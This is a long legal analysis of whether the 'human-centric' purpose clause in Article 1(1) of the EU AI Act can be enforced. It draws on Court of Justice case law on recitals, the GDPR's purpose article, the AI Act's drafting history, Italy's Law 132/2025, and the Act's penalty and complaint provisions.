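# Is the "human-centric" purpose clause of the EU AI Act legally enforceable?

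## What the clause says and how EU courts treat purpose clauses and recitals

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some AI practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring, and imposes transparency rules on certain other systems. Article 1(1), the purpose clause, sets out the Act's aims, which include the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. Whether anyone can enforce that aim, against a company or before a court, depends first on what kind of legal statement the clause is.

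### The wording and the missing definition

The European Commission's *Article 1*, a page in its online guide to the Act, gives the clause as one sentence with four aims. The first is "to improve the functioning of the internal market", so that AI products can circulate between member states under one set of rules. The second is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The third is to ensure a high level of protection against the harmful effects of AI for health, safety and the rights in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has bound the EU since 2009 and ranks above ordinary legislation. This aim also covers democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. The fourth is to support innovation.

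The sentence does not rank these aims, so a software seller who wants fewer obstacles and a job applicant who wants more protection can both quote it. The rules first appear in Article 1(2), which lists what the Act "lays down", including prohibitions, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and enforcement.

The Act does not define "human-centric". Neither that term nor "trustworthy" is among the seventy definitions in Article 3 of the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces. When legislators amended the Act in July 2026, they added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to Article 3 and a mention of small mid-caps to the list of rules in Article 1, but they left Article 1(1) unchanged.

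The recitals, the numbered paragraphs in the preamble that give reasons for the articles, help a little. Recital 1 mostly repeats the purpose clause. It adds that the Act's aims should be pursued "in accordance with Union values", and that the Act secures free movement by stopping member states from restricting AI systems unless it explicitly allows them to. Recital 6 comes closer to an explanation, saying that AI should be a human-centric technology, "a tool for people", whose ultimate aim is to increase human well-being. Recital 27 is more concrete. *Posthumanistic Considerations for the Human-Centric Approach to European Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Krištofík, 2026) summarises it as tying the human-centric approach to data governance, fairness, non-discrimination, diversity, traceable and explainable processes, and continuing assessment of their impact.

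Those items go back to the High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission appointed in 2018 to advise it. The group's 2019 ethics guidelines are not binding, but their glossary, which Krištofík quotes in full, defines the human-centric approach. The approach "strives to ensure that human values are central" to how people develop, deploy, use and monitor AI systems. It does so through respect for fundamental rights, including those in the EU Treaties and the Charter, all of which rest on human dignity. The definition also covers the natural environment, other living beings that are "part of the human ecosystem", and the flourishing of future generations.

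A judge who needed a meaning for "human-centric" could reasonably start there. Krištofík criticises the definition but still thinks that reading the Act through the guidelines follows the Act's own stated intention, citing Recital 7. He also concedes that negotiation and lobbying changed the group's recommendations before they became law. The definition may not help a judge much, though. Its firmest element is respect for fundamental rights, which Article 1(1) already mentions a few words later, so "human-centric" would be close to redundant if it meant only that. Any further meaning would have to come from well-being, ecosystems and future generations, where the definition is vaguest.

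### Four things "enforceable" can mean

People who ask whether the clause is enforceable may mean any of four things, and answering yes to one does not imply the same answer for the others.

- It could be a source of duties. Article 1(1) would then oblige companies to make or use only human-centric AI, and a company could break the law without breaching any other article.
- It could be a ground for a penalty. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems under the Act, would fine a company and name Article 1(1) as the provision infringed.
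- It could be an aid to interpreting other articles. A court unsure how to read one of them would prefer the reading that better serves the aims in Article 1(1). Lawyers call this purposive, or teleological, interpretation.
- It could be a yardstick for validity. A court would annul a measure that the Commission had adopted under the Act, because the measure worked against those aims.

Duties and penalties are hard to separate in practice, since an authority can hardly penalise the breach of a clause that imposes no duty. Using the clause to interpret the Act requires much less than enforcing it directly, but there must still be an operative provision to interpret, meaning an article that itself imposes a duty, grants a right or confers a power.

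### What a recital can do

The Court of Justice, the final authority on interpreting EU law, explained the limits of recitals in two cases about cattle.

In *Nilsson & Ors* (1998), the European Court of Justice held that a preamble has "no binding legal force" and that no one may use it to derogate from the actual provisions of the act. Swedish prosecutors had charged three people over the insemination of cows with semen from Belgian Blue bulls, a breed with a gene for excess muscle that makes Caesarean births more frequent. An EU directive barred member states from prohibiting the use of semen from pure-bred bulls that another member state had accepted after prescribed tests, and Belgium had accepted these bulls. But one of the directive's recitals called for breeders to avoid "any impairment of the pedigree", and the Swedish court asked whether a member state could rely on it to keep the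 semen out. The Court ruled that it could not, adding that it saw no contradiction between the recital and the article because the tests were the directive's own way of protecting the pedigree. The Court therefore didn't have to resolve a real conflict between the two, although it stated its rule without that qualification.

The older case is a better match for Recital 6. In the European Court of Justice's *Casa Fleischhandels-GmbH v Bundesanstalt für landwirtschaftliche Marktordnung* (1989), a German meat trader had received public aid for storing beef. The general rule allowed aid only for meat from animals slaughtered no more than six days before storage. Several temporary regulations had extended this limit to ten days. The 1976 regulation that governed two of Casa's contracts had a recital in its German version about the need to adapt the time limit, but no article that adapted it. Some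 of Casa's meat had gone into storage after the sixth day, and the agency wanted the aid back.

The Court held that the six-day limit applied because a recital "may cast light on the interpretation" of a legal rule but cannot itself be one. It also noted that the recital was missing from every other language version. The legislator had announced a change in the preamble but had not made it in the articles. Recital 6 has the same form, stating that AI "should be" human-centric. If no article makes that a requirement, a company cannot breach it under the reasoning in *Casa Fleischhandel*.

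### What an article that only states an aim can do

Article 1(1) is in the Act's enacted articles, not its preamble, so the objection that a preamble has no binding force does not apply to it, and a court has to give it some effect. In that respect it is stronger than anything in Recitals 1, 6 or 27.

Article 1(1) is still not worded as a duty, unlike Article 4(1) on AI literacy, which says that "Providers and deployers of AI systems shall take measures" to support their staff's understanding of AI (*Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). The literacy obligation is mild, and the next sentence makes it milder by adding that nobody has to guarantee a specific level of literacy, but it is clear who has to act and what they have to do. The grammatical subject of Article 1(1) is "the purpose of this Regulation", and the clause has no addressee and no "shall". It also refers only to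 promoting the uptake of one kind of AI, which does not forbid the other kinds. The European Parliament did propose a real duty in 2023, in an Article 4a that the final Act left out (today's Article 4a, on bias detection, is unrelated).

The Court has considered this type of aim before, in a Treaty. Fernando Giménez Zaera was drawing a Spanish retirement pension from earlier private-sector work while employed in the public service. The authorities suspended his pension under a 1983 Spanish law that prohibited combining the two. Article 2 of the treaty of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, included the aim of promoting "an accelerated raising of the standard of living". A Spanish labour court asked whether a law that cut people's income could be compatible with that aim.

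In *Giménez Zaera v Instituto Nacional de la Seguridad Social* (1987), the European Court of Justice held that a treaty aim of raising the standard of living could neither impose obligations on member states nor confer rights on individuals, because it was in general terms and depended on the creation of the common market and the gradual alignment of economic policies. Both reasons apply fairly well to Article 1(1). "Human-centric" is at least as general as "standard of living", which economists can at least try to measure. Article 1(2) lists the rules through which the Act pursues its aims, so the aims depend on those rules in much the same way. The analogy is imperfect because the treaty addresses states, while other articles of the Act bind companies directly. The Court has also never said that every statement of aims in a regulation must fail for the same reasons.

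Giménez Zaera's case also involved Article 117 of the same treaty, on better working and living conditions, which the Court described as a programme. The Court held that a programme still has some legal effect, and that its objectives are "an important aid" for interpreting other provisions of the Treaty and secondary legislation in the social field. Although the Court rejected the claim, it therefore accepted enforceability in the interpretive sense.

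It is less clear whether "human-centric" can be used to test a measure's validity. The Court in *Giménez Zaera* would not review national measures against the objectives in Article 117, which weighs against such a use, but the measure there was Spain's own pension law. A Commission measure under the AI Act is different because the Commission has only the powers that the Act gives it. For example, Article 2(13) of the amended Act requires the Commission to adopt measures by August 2027 that specify where certain high-risk requirements may be limited because other product laws already give equivalent protection. Such a limitation must not reduce "the overall level of protection" under the Act, and a challenger would surely plead that condition first. Article 1(1) might then help the court decide what "level of protection" means, which is again a question of interpretation.

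### A purpose article at work: Article 1 of the GDPR

Like the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, opens with an article on its subject matter and objectives. The European Court of Justice regularly draws on that article, and it set out its method unusually clearly in *UZ v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2023).

UZ, who had applied for asylum in Germany, challenged a decision of the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees in the administrative court in Wiesbaden. The Office sent the court an electronic file it had compiled. The court asked for two documents that the GDPR requires, an arrangement between joint controllers (Article 26) and a record of processing activities (Article 30), but the Office produced neither. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their data erased if it has been "unlawfully processed", and Article 18 gives a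 related right to restrict its use. The question was whether the missing documents made the processing unlawful. If so, the Wiesbaden judges worried, they would be taking part in unlawful processing by reading the file, contrary to the GDPR's objective of protecting fundamental rights.

The Court of Justice started with the wording. "Unlawfully" in Article 17 refers back to the principle in Article 5 that processing must be lawful, and Article 6, entitled "Lawfulness of processing", gives an exhaustive list of six grounds for lawful processing. Articles 7 to 11 add detail to the conditions. Having a joint-controller arrangement or a processing record is not one of the six grounds, and Articles 26 and 30 do not add detail to anything in Articles 5 or 6. On the wording, the processing was not unlawful merely because the documents were missing.

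The court next considered the context. The GDPR puts its "principles" in one chapter and the "general obligations" of controllers, including Articles 26 and 30, in another. The fines follow the same division. A breach of Articles 26 or 30 can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, and a breach of Articles 5 or 6 up to twice as much.

The Court turned to the purpose only after that. It read Article 1 and recitals 1 and 10 as setting the objective of a high level of protection for fundamental rights, in particular privacy in the processing of personal data. The Court reasoned that records and arrangements serve that objective, but that a missing record or arrangement does not by itself show that anyone's rights have suffered. UZ therefore had no right to erasure on this ground. Other remedies remained, such as a complaint to the supervisory authority, an order to comply,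 or compensation for damage.

Article 1 helped the Court fix the meaning of an operative provision, which a mere declaration could not have done. But the Court turned to it last, and said that it "supported" the literal reading. The Wiesbaden judges had drawn the opposite concern from the same objective, which is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes to win a case on purpose alone. The protection of fundamental rights is so broad a purpose that it fitted both answers, and the Court had to use the wording and structure to choose between them.

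The order is not always so strict. In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the European Court of Justice recalled the objective in Article 1 as a preliminary point. The case concerned an advertising industry body that sets rules for recording internet users' consent. The Court then held that such a body can be a joint controller of the data even without direct access to them, but is not automatically a joint controller for what third parties do with the data afterwards.

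A purpose can also add substance, most clearly in a case about automated decisions. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice read this as a genuine right to an explanation, which a complex formula could not satisfy. The court relied partly on the GDPR's general objective of strong protection, without naming Article 1, but it seems to have given more weight to more specific purposes. People need to understand an automated decision to use their right under Article 22(3) to contest it, and recital 71 expressly mentions an explanation. The recital helped to give a fairly open phrase a demanding meaning, as *Casa Fleischhandel* allows, but the phrase was already in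 an article that granted a right.

None of these judgments is about the AI Act, so applying them to Article 1(1) is an inference. Suppose a dispute arose over whether a company that hands its staff a manual has taken "measures to support the development of AI literacy" under Article 4(1). If the Court followed its usual method, it would look at those words, the surrounding articles and the Act's aims. The staff could cite the promotion of human-centric AI, and the company could cite the support of innovation from the same sentence. "Human-centric" also has weaker legal support than the GDPR's objective, which is backed by a right in Article 8 of the Charter and a long line of judgments on it, while "human-centric" is backed by a recital and a non-binding glossary. A court that wanted something firmer from Article 1(1) would probably rely instead on the words about fundamental rights that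 follow the phrase.

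## Attempts to write the principle into law: the European Parliament in 2023 and Italy in 2025

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no purpose clause. Article 1 only listed the rules that the regulation would lay down, and Recital 1 gave the purpose as improving the internal market. The human-centric idea appeared in the explanatory memorandum, which does not become law. The memorandum in the Spanish version, the European Commission's *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021), describes AI as an instrument for people that should ultimately increase human well-being. It concludes that the rules on AI should be centred on people so that the public can trust the technology. At this stage "human-centric" described good legislation, and nobody had proposed it as a legal standard for AI products.

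### How the wording reached Article 1

Parliament added the clause in its amendments of 14 June 2023, as a new first paragraph of Article 1. The Commission's text had no equivalent paragraph, as a side-by-side comparison of the two texts shows (European Parliament, 2024). The new paragraph listed the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy AI first, then protection against harm, and finally innovation. It did not mention the internal market, which Parliament kept in its version of Recital 1 but moved from first place to last.

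The member states' governments then had to agree, because they pass EU laws jointly with Parliament through the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) is a note of 25 September preparing the next round of talks. In it, the Presidency asked the other governments whether they could accept the new opening of Article 1 "with references to democracy and rule of law". The Presidency did not single out "human-centric", and under that heading it most stressed the exemption for national security. One preparatory note is weak evidence of what 27 governments thought, but a government that expected the phrase to bind every AI company in Europe would probably have wanted to discuss it.

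The final Article 1(1) puts the internal market first and human-centric AI second. Recital 1 already had that order in Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft Status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the negotiated draft. The negotiators may have chosen this order to fit the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Parliament had listed democracy, the rule of law and the environment alongside fundamental rights, while the final text includes them among the rights in the Charter. The negotiators kept the words "human-centric and trustworthy".

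Negotiators cut more from the recital on human-centric AI. Parliament's Recital 4a required AI to be a human-centric technology "as a pre-requisite". It explained that AI should above all benefit society and the common good, and that it should "not substitute human autonomy or assume the loss of individual freedom". By January 2024 the negotiators had kept the pre-requisite but replaced the explanation with the "tool for people" wording now in Recital 6. That wording is almost identical to the Commission's in its 2021 memorandum. They also removed a call for safeguards and a reference to international human rights law.

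This matters for interpretation, the only use of the phrase that the case law on recitals and statements of purpose clearly supports. A rejected job applicant could have based an argument on a recital against substituting human autonomy, because it described something AI should not do to people. An argument based on "a tool for people" is much harder to make, because software that screens out applicants is also a tool for people, namely recruiters.

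### Parliament's Article 4a

In the same vote, Parliament also adopted Amendment 213, which proposed Article 4a, "General principles applicable to all AI systems". This article would have turned the idea into an instruction to companies.

Article 4a of Parliament's version placed the duty on "operators", a term that covered almost everyone in the supply chain: providers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. The duty applied whatever the level of risk, so the maker of a spam filter would have come under it as well as the maker of recruitment software. *Konsolidierte Fassung der KI-Verordnung (EP-Vorschlag)*, a German consolidation of Parliament's version by the law firm Taylor Wessing, shows Article 4a in Title I with the definitions, ahead of the titles on prohibited practices and high-risk systems.

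These operators had to make their "best efforts" to develop and use AI in line with a set of principles. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a summary of the vote, paraphrases this as "make every effort". Lawyers usually understand such wording as a duty to try. A company would breach it by failing to make a serious attempt, but not simply because its system turned out badly. An authority would therefore have had to show what more the company could reasonably have done.

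There were six principles:

- Human agency and oversight: AI should serve people, respect their dignity and autonomy, and remain under appropriate human control.
- Technical robustness and safety: developers should minimise unintended harm and make systems resilient to misuse by malicious third parties.
- Privacy and data governance: operators should follow data protection law and use data of high quality and integrity.
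- Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with AI, and its workings should be traceable and explainable.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: operators should involve a range of people and avoid discriminatory effects and unfair biases that the law prohibits.
- Social and environmental well-being: AI should be sustainable and benefit everyone, and operators should monitor its long-term effects on individuals, society and democracy.

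Parliament took these principles from the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines, which also include a seventh requirement, accountability. According to Article 4a, following the principles would promote a coherent human-centric European approach to AI. Article 4a was therefore the closest any draft came to giving "human-centric" a meaning that companies had to act on.

The article's second paragraph weakened this considerably. For high-risk systems, it treated the principles as translated into the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 and the related obligations, so a provider that met those requirements also complied with the principles. Providers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as chatbots, had separate articles to follow. For AI systems generally, operators could apply the principles through transparency rules, technical standards or codes of conduct,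 but the paragraph specified that this created no new obligations under the regulation.

So the "shall" in the first paragraph added nothing for high-risk systems, and a disclaimer weakened it for all others. The maker of the spam filter would surely have quoted that disclaimer. A court might have tried to give "best efforts" some meaning, perhaps by requiring companies at least to consider the principles, but the duty Parliament proposed was weaker than its first sentence suggests.

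### What became of the article

The final Act has no such duty. The principles are in Recital 27, which restores accountability to the list and describes the principles as non-binding. Most of the definitions are nearly identical to those in Article 4a, but the recital drops the mandatory "shall" from the definition of transparency. Parliament's version said that AI systems "shall be developed and used" in a way that allows traceability, while the recital says that they "are developed and used" in that way.

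Recital 27 also recommends the principles as a basis for codes of conduct, which Article 95 covers. The "shall" in that article is addressed to the AI Office (the Commission's department for AI) and the member states, which must encourage and facilitate two kinds of code. One is for providers who want to apply some of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. The other is open to all AI systems and can include elements of the EU's ethics guidelines, as well as goals such as environmental sustainability and AI literacy.

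Companies are free to ignore both kinds. A company that advertises that it has signed a code takes on some legal risk, because EU consumer law treats breaking that code as misleading if the commitment broken is firm and verifiable. A promise to be human-centric probably would not qualify, unlike a promise to delete applicants' data after six months.

### Did lawmakers decide against a duty?

Parliament proposed a general duty of human-centric AI in Article 4a, but the final text leaves it out, keeping only a non-binding recital and a system of voluntary codes for this purpose. The public documents don't give a reason for the omission, so we can't conclude from the omission alone that lawmakers considered the duty and rejected it. The Council of the European Union did not include Article 4a in its September 2023 list of provisionally agreed articles or among the three topics for political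 agreement in October.

Negotiators may have dropped the article for at least two reasons. Governments may have objected to a vague duty on every operator, or the negotiators may have thought the article redundant, since under its own terms it was satisfied by other provisions and created no new obligations. The reason matters because if lawmakers rejected the principles, a company could argue that courts should not bring them back by reading the high-risk requirements broadly, whereas if lawmakers only found the article redundant, the principles remain a good guide to those requirements. Recital 27 fits the second explanation somewhat better, since lawmakers who rejected the principles would be unlikely to keep their definitions.

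The Court of Justice uses drafting history to supplement wording, context and purpose. In *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* (2013), Inuit groups and others challenged the EU's restrictions on trade in seal products. They could sue on easier terms if the restrictions were a "regulatory act", which the Treaty does not define. The Court ruled against them on this point. It held that the origins of a provision may be relevant to its interpretation. It looked at the preparatory work for the failed European constitution, where the term came from, and found that the drafters had not meant to relax the conditions for challenging legislation.

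The limits are clearer in *Antonissen* (1991), a case on how long a citizen of one member state may stay in another to look for work. The governments had recorded in the Council's minutes that three months was enough, but the Court refused to use that statement to interpret the legislation because the provision's wording did not refer to it.

Article 4a falls between these cases. Parliament published its amendment, so anyone can compare it with the final text, which was not possible with a statement in Council minutes. But the omission of Article 4a doesn't show what the drafters intended, whereas the preparatory work in *Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami* did. A court would probably mention the omission, if at all, only to confirm a conclusion it had already drawn from the wording of Article 1(1).

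Parliament adopted the purpose clause and Article 4a on the same day, as separate amendments. If it had believed that the purpose clause already obliged companies to pursue human-centric AI, it would have had little reason to add a provision telling them to make their best efforts. Parliament, which first proposed the clause, therefore seems to have regarded it as a statement of aims. This is a better argument because it holds regardless of why Article 4a was dropped. It doesn't settle what the Council thought, but the Council is unlikely to have read more into the clause than Parliament did.

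### A best-efforts duty in the wrong place

At least one piece of legal scholarship attributes the duty from Article 4a to the final Act. *Data Portability Revisited* (Fenwick, Fertik and colleagues, 2025) argues that people should have much more control over their personal data, and surveys several EU laws. It says that Article 1 of the final Act "mandates all operators to make their best efforts" towards a human-centric European approach to AI.

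Article 1 does not do this. Fenwick and colleagues quote Article 1(1) in their footnote to the claim, and the quotation does not mention operators, efforts or a mandate. The claim's wording matches the first paragraph of Parliament's Article 4a. They cite Amendment 213 in the preceding footnote, for their list of principles, so they most likely carried a sentence about the 2023 draft over to the final Act. Their article covers developments up to September 2024, and the Official Journal had published the Act in July, so timing does not explain the mistake.

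They also write that Recital 4a "has not survived the legislative process", which is half right. The sentence on human autonomy and individual freedom was removed, but the statement that AI should be a human-centric technology, which they quote from the same recital, is now in Recital 6.

Neither mistake does much harm to Fenwick and colleagues' argument about data portability. But the first would matter a great deal to a lawyer who cited the article as authority for a general duty on AI companies. It also can't be defended as a bold interpretation, because Fenwick and colleagues offer no reasoning that leads from a stated purpose to an obligation of best efforts.

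The AI Act has had a new Article 4a since July 2026, and its number could cause further confusion because the article has no connection with Parliament's general principles. Recital 9 of the amending regulation, the European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), explains that providers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive personal data, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The new article extends this exceptional permission to deployers of such systems and to providers and deployers of other AI.

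### Italy's Law 132/2025

Italy has gone further than the EU in one respect, by putting principles of this kind into the articles of a statute. Article 1 of Law 132 of 23 September 2025 states that the law promotes the correct, transparent and responsible use of AI "in an anthropocentric dimension". The Italian version of the AI Act uses the same adjective, *antropocentrica*, for "human-centric". Another stated aim of the article is to seize the opportunities of AI, so it contains much the same tension between protection and business as the EU clause.

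Burelli (2026), in *Principi e finalità della legge italiana*, describes Article 1 as programmatic, meaning that it sets a direction for the rest of the law. She sees it as a general clause for interpreting and applying the provisions that follow, including those that the government will adopt under delegated powers. She interprets it using the Italian bill's impact assessment, which refers to placing human self-determination at the centre of every use of AI. This wording is more specific than anything in the AI Act's recitals and rather close to the sentence on autonomy that Parliament lost in the negotiations.

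Burelli, though, criticises the Italian law for restating the AI Act's aims, because readers may come to think that the principle has its legal basis in Italian law. In 1973 the Court of Justice found against Italy for reproducing EU regulations in a way that obscured their legal nature. Article 1(2) of the Italian law reduces this risk by requiring courts to interpret the law in conformity with the AI Act, but she considers the provision superfluous because EU regulations take precedence anyway. She adds that Article 1 of the AI Act is directly applicable. Direct applicability makes the article part of Italian law without any implementing measure, but it does not turn a statement of purpose into a duty.

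Article 3 of the Italian law goes further. Its third paragraph says that AI systems and models "must be developed and applied" with respect for human autonomy and decision-making, the prevention of harm, transparency and explainability, and with human oversight. Anrò (2026), in *I principi generali della legge italiana sull'IA*, also calls this article programmatic, but argues that its principles do more than guide interpretation. On this reading, they are ethical principles that "become (or aspire to become)" legal ones, and standards for judging the conduct of public bodies and private companies.

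Anrò contrasts this with the AI Act, which refers to the expert group's ethical principles in Recital 7 without formalising them. Citing the legal scholar Marco Orofino, she writes that the Act acknowledges the principles' relevance but leaves them in a "metajuridical" role, outside the law proper. This agrees with the drafting history, although Parliament had tried to make the principles part of the law.

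The qualification in "become (or aspire to become)" is necessary because Article 3(5) provides that the Italian law creates no obligations beyond those in the AI Act. Anrò finds this provision redundant too, since member states cannot add to a regulation that harmonises rules across the EU except where it allows them to. If someone sued an Italian company because its low-risk chatbot failed to respect human autonomy, the company would point to Article 3(5), and the court would have to look for a matching obligation in the AI Act. If it found none, Article 3(3) could hardly supply one. The principles have more scope to influence the interpretation of Italy's own rules, such as those on AI in healthcare, employment and the courts.

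For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a matching obligation: providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Pellizzone, in *Principi generali dell'IA*, a commentary on that article, traces the requirement to an anthropocentric choice. She argues that lawmakers insisted on human control where rights are at stake, even though nobody has shown that humans always supervise AI better than another machine would. Here the human-centric idea does bind companies, but through an article that assigns providers a defined task. Pellizzone finds even Article 14 vague about how oversight should work in practice, and calls the Italian law's approach unsatisfactory because it merely repeats the requirement as a general principle.

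Neither Burelli nor Anrò cites an Italian judgment that applies the anthropocentric principle, which is unsurprising because the law was passed in September 2025. The claim that Article 3 sets standards of legality for private companies therefore rests on the article's wording and Anrò's commentary. An Italian judge would have a good reason to reject that claim because of Article 3(5).

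## What the Charter adds and what authorities can enforce

The best argument for giving Article 1(1) some legal force starts from the Charter. A stated aim carries considerably more weight if it matches a right that courts must already respect.

### Reading the Act in conformity with the Charter

Antje von Ungern-Sternberg, a legal scholar, argues in her introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025) that courts and authorities must interpret the AI Act in conformity with fundamental rights. One of the Court of Justice's tasks is to ensure that they interpret all EU legislation this way, even laws that never mention such rights, because the Charter ranks higher. She says this applies all the more to the AI Act because its lawmakers showed that they intended to protect fundamental rights. She lists references to these rights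 in 42 recitals and in 16 articles of the first four chapters, and finds the intention very clear in Article 1.

This kind of reading helps when a provision could mean more than one thing. Article 9, for example, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights. A provider of recruitment software might test whether it disadvantages women but ignore disabled applicants, and argue that Article 9 lets it choose which rights to consider. A court would have a strong reason to disagree, since Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination based on sex and disability. If the court disagreed, the provider would have breached Article 9 and an authority could fine it.

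However, a court can only choose between readings that the Act's wording allows, so it can't add a duty that no article contains. The Charter also doesn't always favour the person affected by an AI system, because it protects the freedom to conduct a business too. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Charter permits limits on rights if they are proportionate and respect the essence of the right, and adds that it is unclear how the Act balances innovation against rights. Von Ungern-Sternberg herself wants to spare AI companies undue burdens. She thinks experience with the GDPR showed that some of its obligations are too broad, or that people read them too broadly.

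Marion Ho-Dac, a legal scholar at Artois University, gives the Act's purpose a larger role in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ho-Dac on The EU AI Act* (2026). She sees the Act as part of the EU's product safety policy, but one that also makes protecting fundamental rights a primary objective. The new concept of a risk of harm to fundamental rights joins the two. Product inspectors already check whether a toaster can burn someone, and under the AI Act they also have to check whether hiring software can discriminate. Ho-Dac argues that the Act "may shape" a new approach to risk based on human rights. The "may" seems right, since she also proposes ways to put the approach into effect.

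Pavlidis (2026) takes a firmer position in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-based Approach to Technological Governance*, describing fundamental rights in the Act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" and not merely as aspirations. Several of the Act's articles support this description. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed high-risk area can escape the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Both articles make a company's duties depend on facts about rights. But these operative articles would have the same effect if the Act had no purpose clause.

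### Whether "human-centric" adds anything

Von Ungern-Sternberg's argument would hold even if "human-centric" were deleted from Article 1(1), because the clause would still mention "fundamental rights enshrined in the Charter". Ho-Dac's would hold too, and her abstract sets it out without using the word. Pavlidis writes that the Act institutionalises a human-centric approach, but he explains this through provisions that protect Charter rights.

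Mantelero (2025) is more critical of the Act but reaches a similar position. He faults it for relying mainly on risk instead of centring on key principles for AI, and concludes that fundamental rights are crucial to guiding human-centred AI. If he is right, judges would interpret "human-centric" in light of those rights, and would get little help from the phrase in interpreting the rights themselves.

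The phrase "human-centric" could have an extra meaning if it prevents AI systems from being treated as legal subjects, which is how Bravo (2025) reads the anthropocentric approach in *AI Act, figure soggettive nella catena di valore dell'intelligenza artificiale*. This matters for legal theory, but a court would rarely need the phrase to reach that conclusion, because the Act already places its duties on providers, deployers and other people or organisations. The phrase might also guide how AI systems are designed. However, Fenwick and colleagues, who regard the human-centric approach as the foundation of EU regulation of AI, concede that the Act gives no clear technological account of what a human-centric system would look like.

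The most promising candidate is the idea that some tasks should remain with people. Von Ungern-Sternberg assumes that AI must not replace a judge's communication with people in the courtroom, or democratic decision-making. This position is strongly human-centric, but she derives it from judicial and democratic rights.

That leaves cases in which a person wants human attention but no particular right is at stake. A job applicant might object that no human read her letter, even though the software treated her fairly. If an article on human involvement were unclear, "human-centric" could lead a court to choose the reading that requires more human involvement. This role is small, and the applicant would still need an article on which to base her objection.

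### Charter rights that people can invoke directly

Without a suitable article to interpret, a person may still be able to rely on a Charter right itself, which lawyers call direct effect. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic conditions: the provision must be clear, precise and unconditional, so that it needs no further implementing measures.

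By one count, the Court of Justice had considered the direct effect of only four Charter provisions. It accepted direct effect for Article 21 on non-discrimination, Article 31(2) on working hours, rest and paid leave, and Article 47 on effective remedies and fair trials. It rejected direct effect for Article 27, on workers' right to information and consultation, because that article "must be given more specific expression in European Union or national law". Whether most other Charter rights have direct effect is uncertain.

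Direct effect matters most in disputes with private companies. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so a bank or an employer can argue that it is not bound. That argument fails for some rights. In *Egenberger* (2018), a woman without a religious denomination was turned down for a job at a Protestant organisation in Germany. The Court held that Article 21 of the Charter was enough by itself to give her a right she could invoke against the employer, and that the national court had to disapply conflicting national law if necessary.

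Article 1(1) of the AI Act would fail all three conditions, because its key term is vague, it addresses nobody and it depends on other rules. Its case is weaker than that of Article 27 of the Charter, because "human-centric" does not identify who has a right or what they should get. Article 27 identifies both (workers or their representatives should get information and consultation in good time), and the Court still found it too dependent on other legislation.

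Human dignity, in Article 1 of the Charter, is probably the right closest to "human-centric". Recital 48 of the AI Act mentions it among 17 rights, which *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* matches to 23 articles of the Charter. Lewis and colleagues note that being on this list gives a right no additional legal standing. If the Court ever accepted that people can invoke dignity directly against companies, dignity would be a much better basis for a claim than Article 1(1) of the AI Act.

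### Fines, complaints and compliant systems

Article 99 makes member states responsible for most penalties and ties the maximum fines to particular provisions. A company that engages in a practice prohibited by Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. The maximum is €15 million or 3% for breaches of other listed duties, including those of providers, importers, distributors and deployers. Neither fine applies to Article 1, which contains the purpose clause.

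The opening paragraph of Article 99 is wider and requires member states to adopt penalties for "infringements of this Regulation". Lawyers could use it for duties outside the numbered lists, such as AI literacy. They couldn't use it for Article 1(1), which contains nothing that a company could infringe, and a member state could hardly add a duty of its own. The Court of Justice has long required a clear and unambiguous legal basis for any penalty, even a non-criminal one. An authority could mention the Act's aims when explaining why a breach was serious, but it would need to prove the breach first.

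Under Article 101, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. One ground is that the provider "infringed the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which is looser wording than the lists in Article 99. The most natural reading is that this means the provisions that impose obligations on these providers, such as Articles 53 and 55 on documentation, copyright and serious risks. An official might try to stretch it to include Article 1(1).

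Article 85 on complaints has the lowest threshold. Anyone with grounds to consider that a company has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, so a complaint could cite only Article 1(1). The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a judicial remedy if a data protection authority fails to handle their complaint. Bravo argues more broadly that people affected by AI have no comprehensive legal status under the Act, and that their remedies are indirect and mostly depend on public enforcement.

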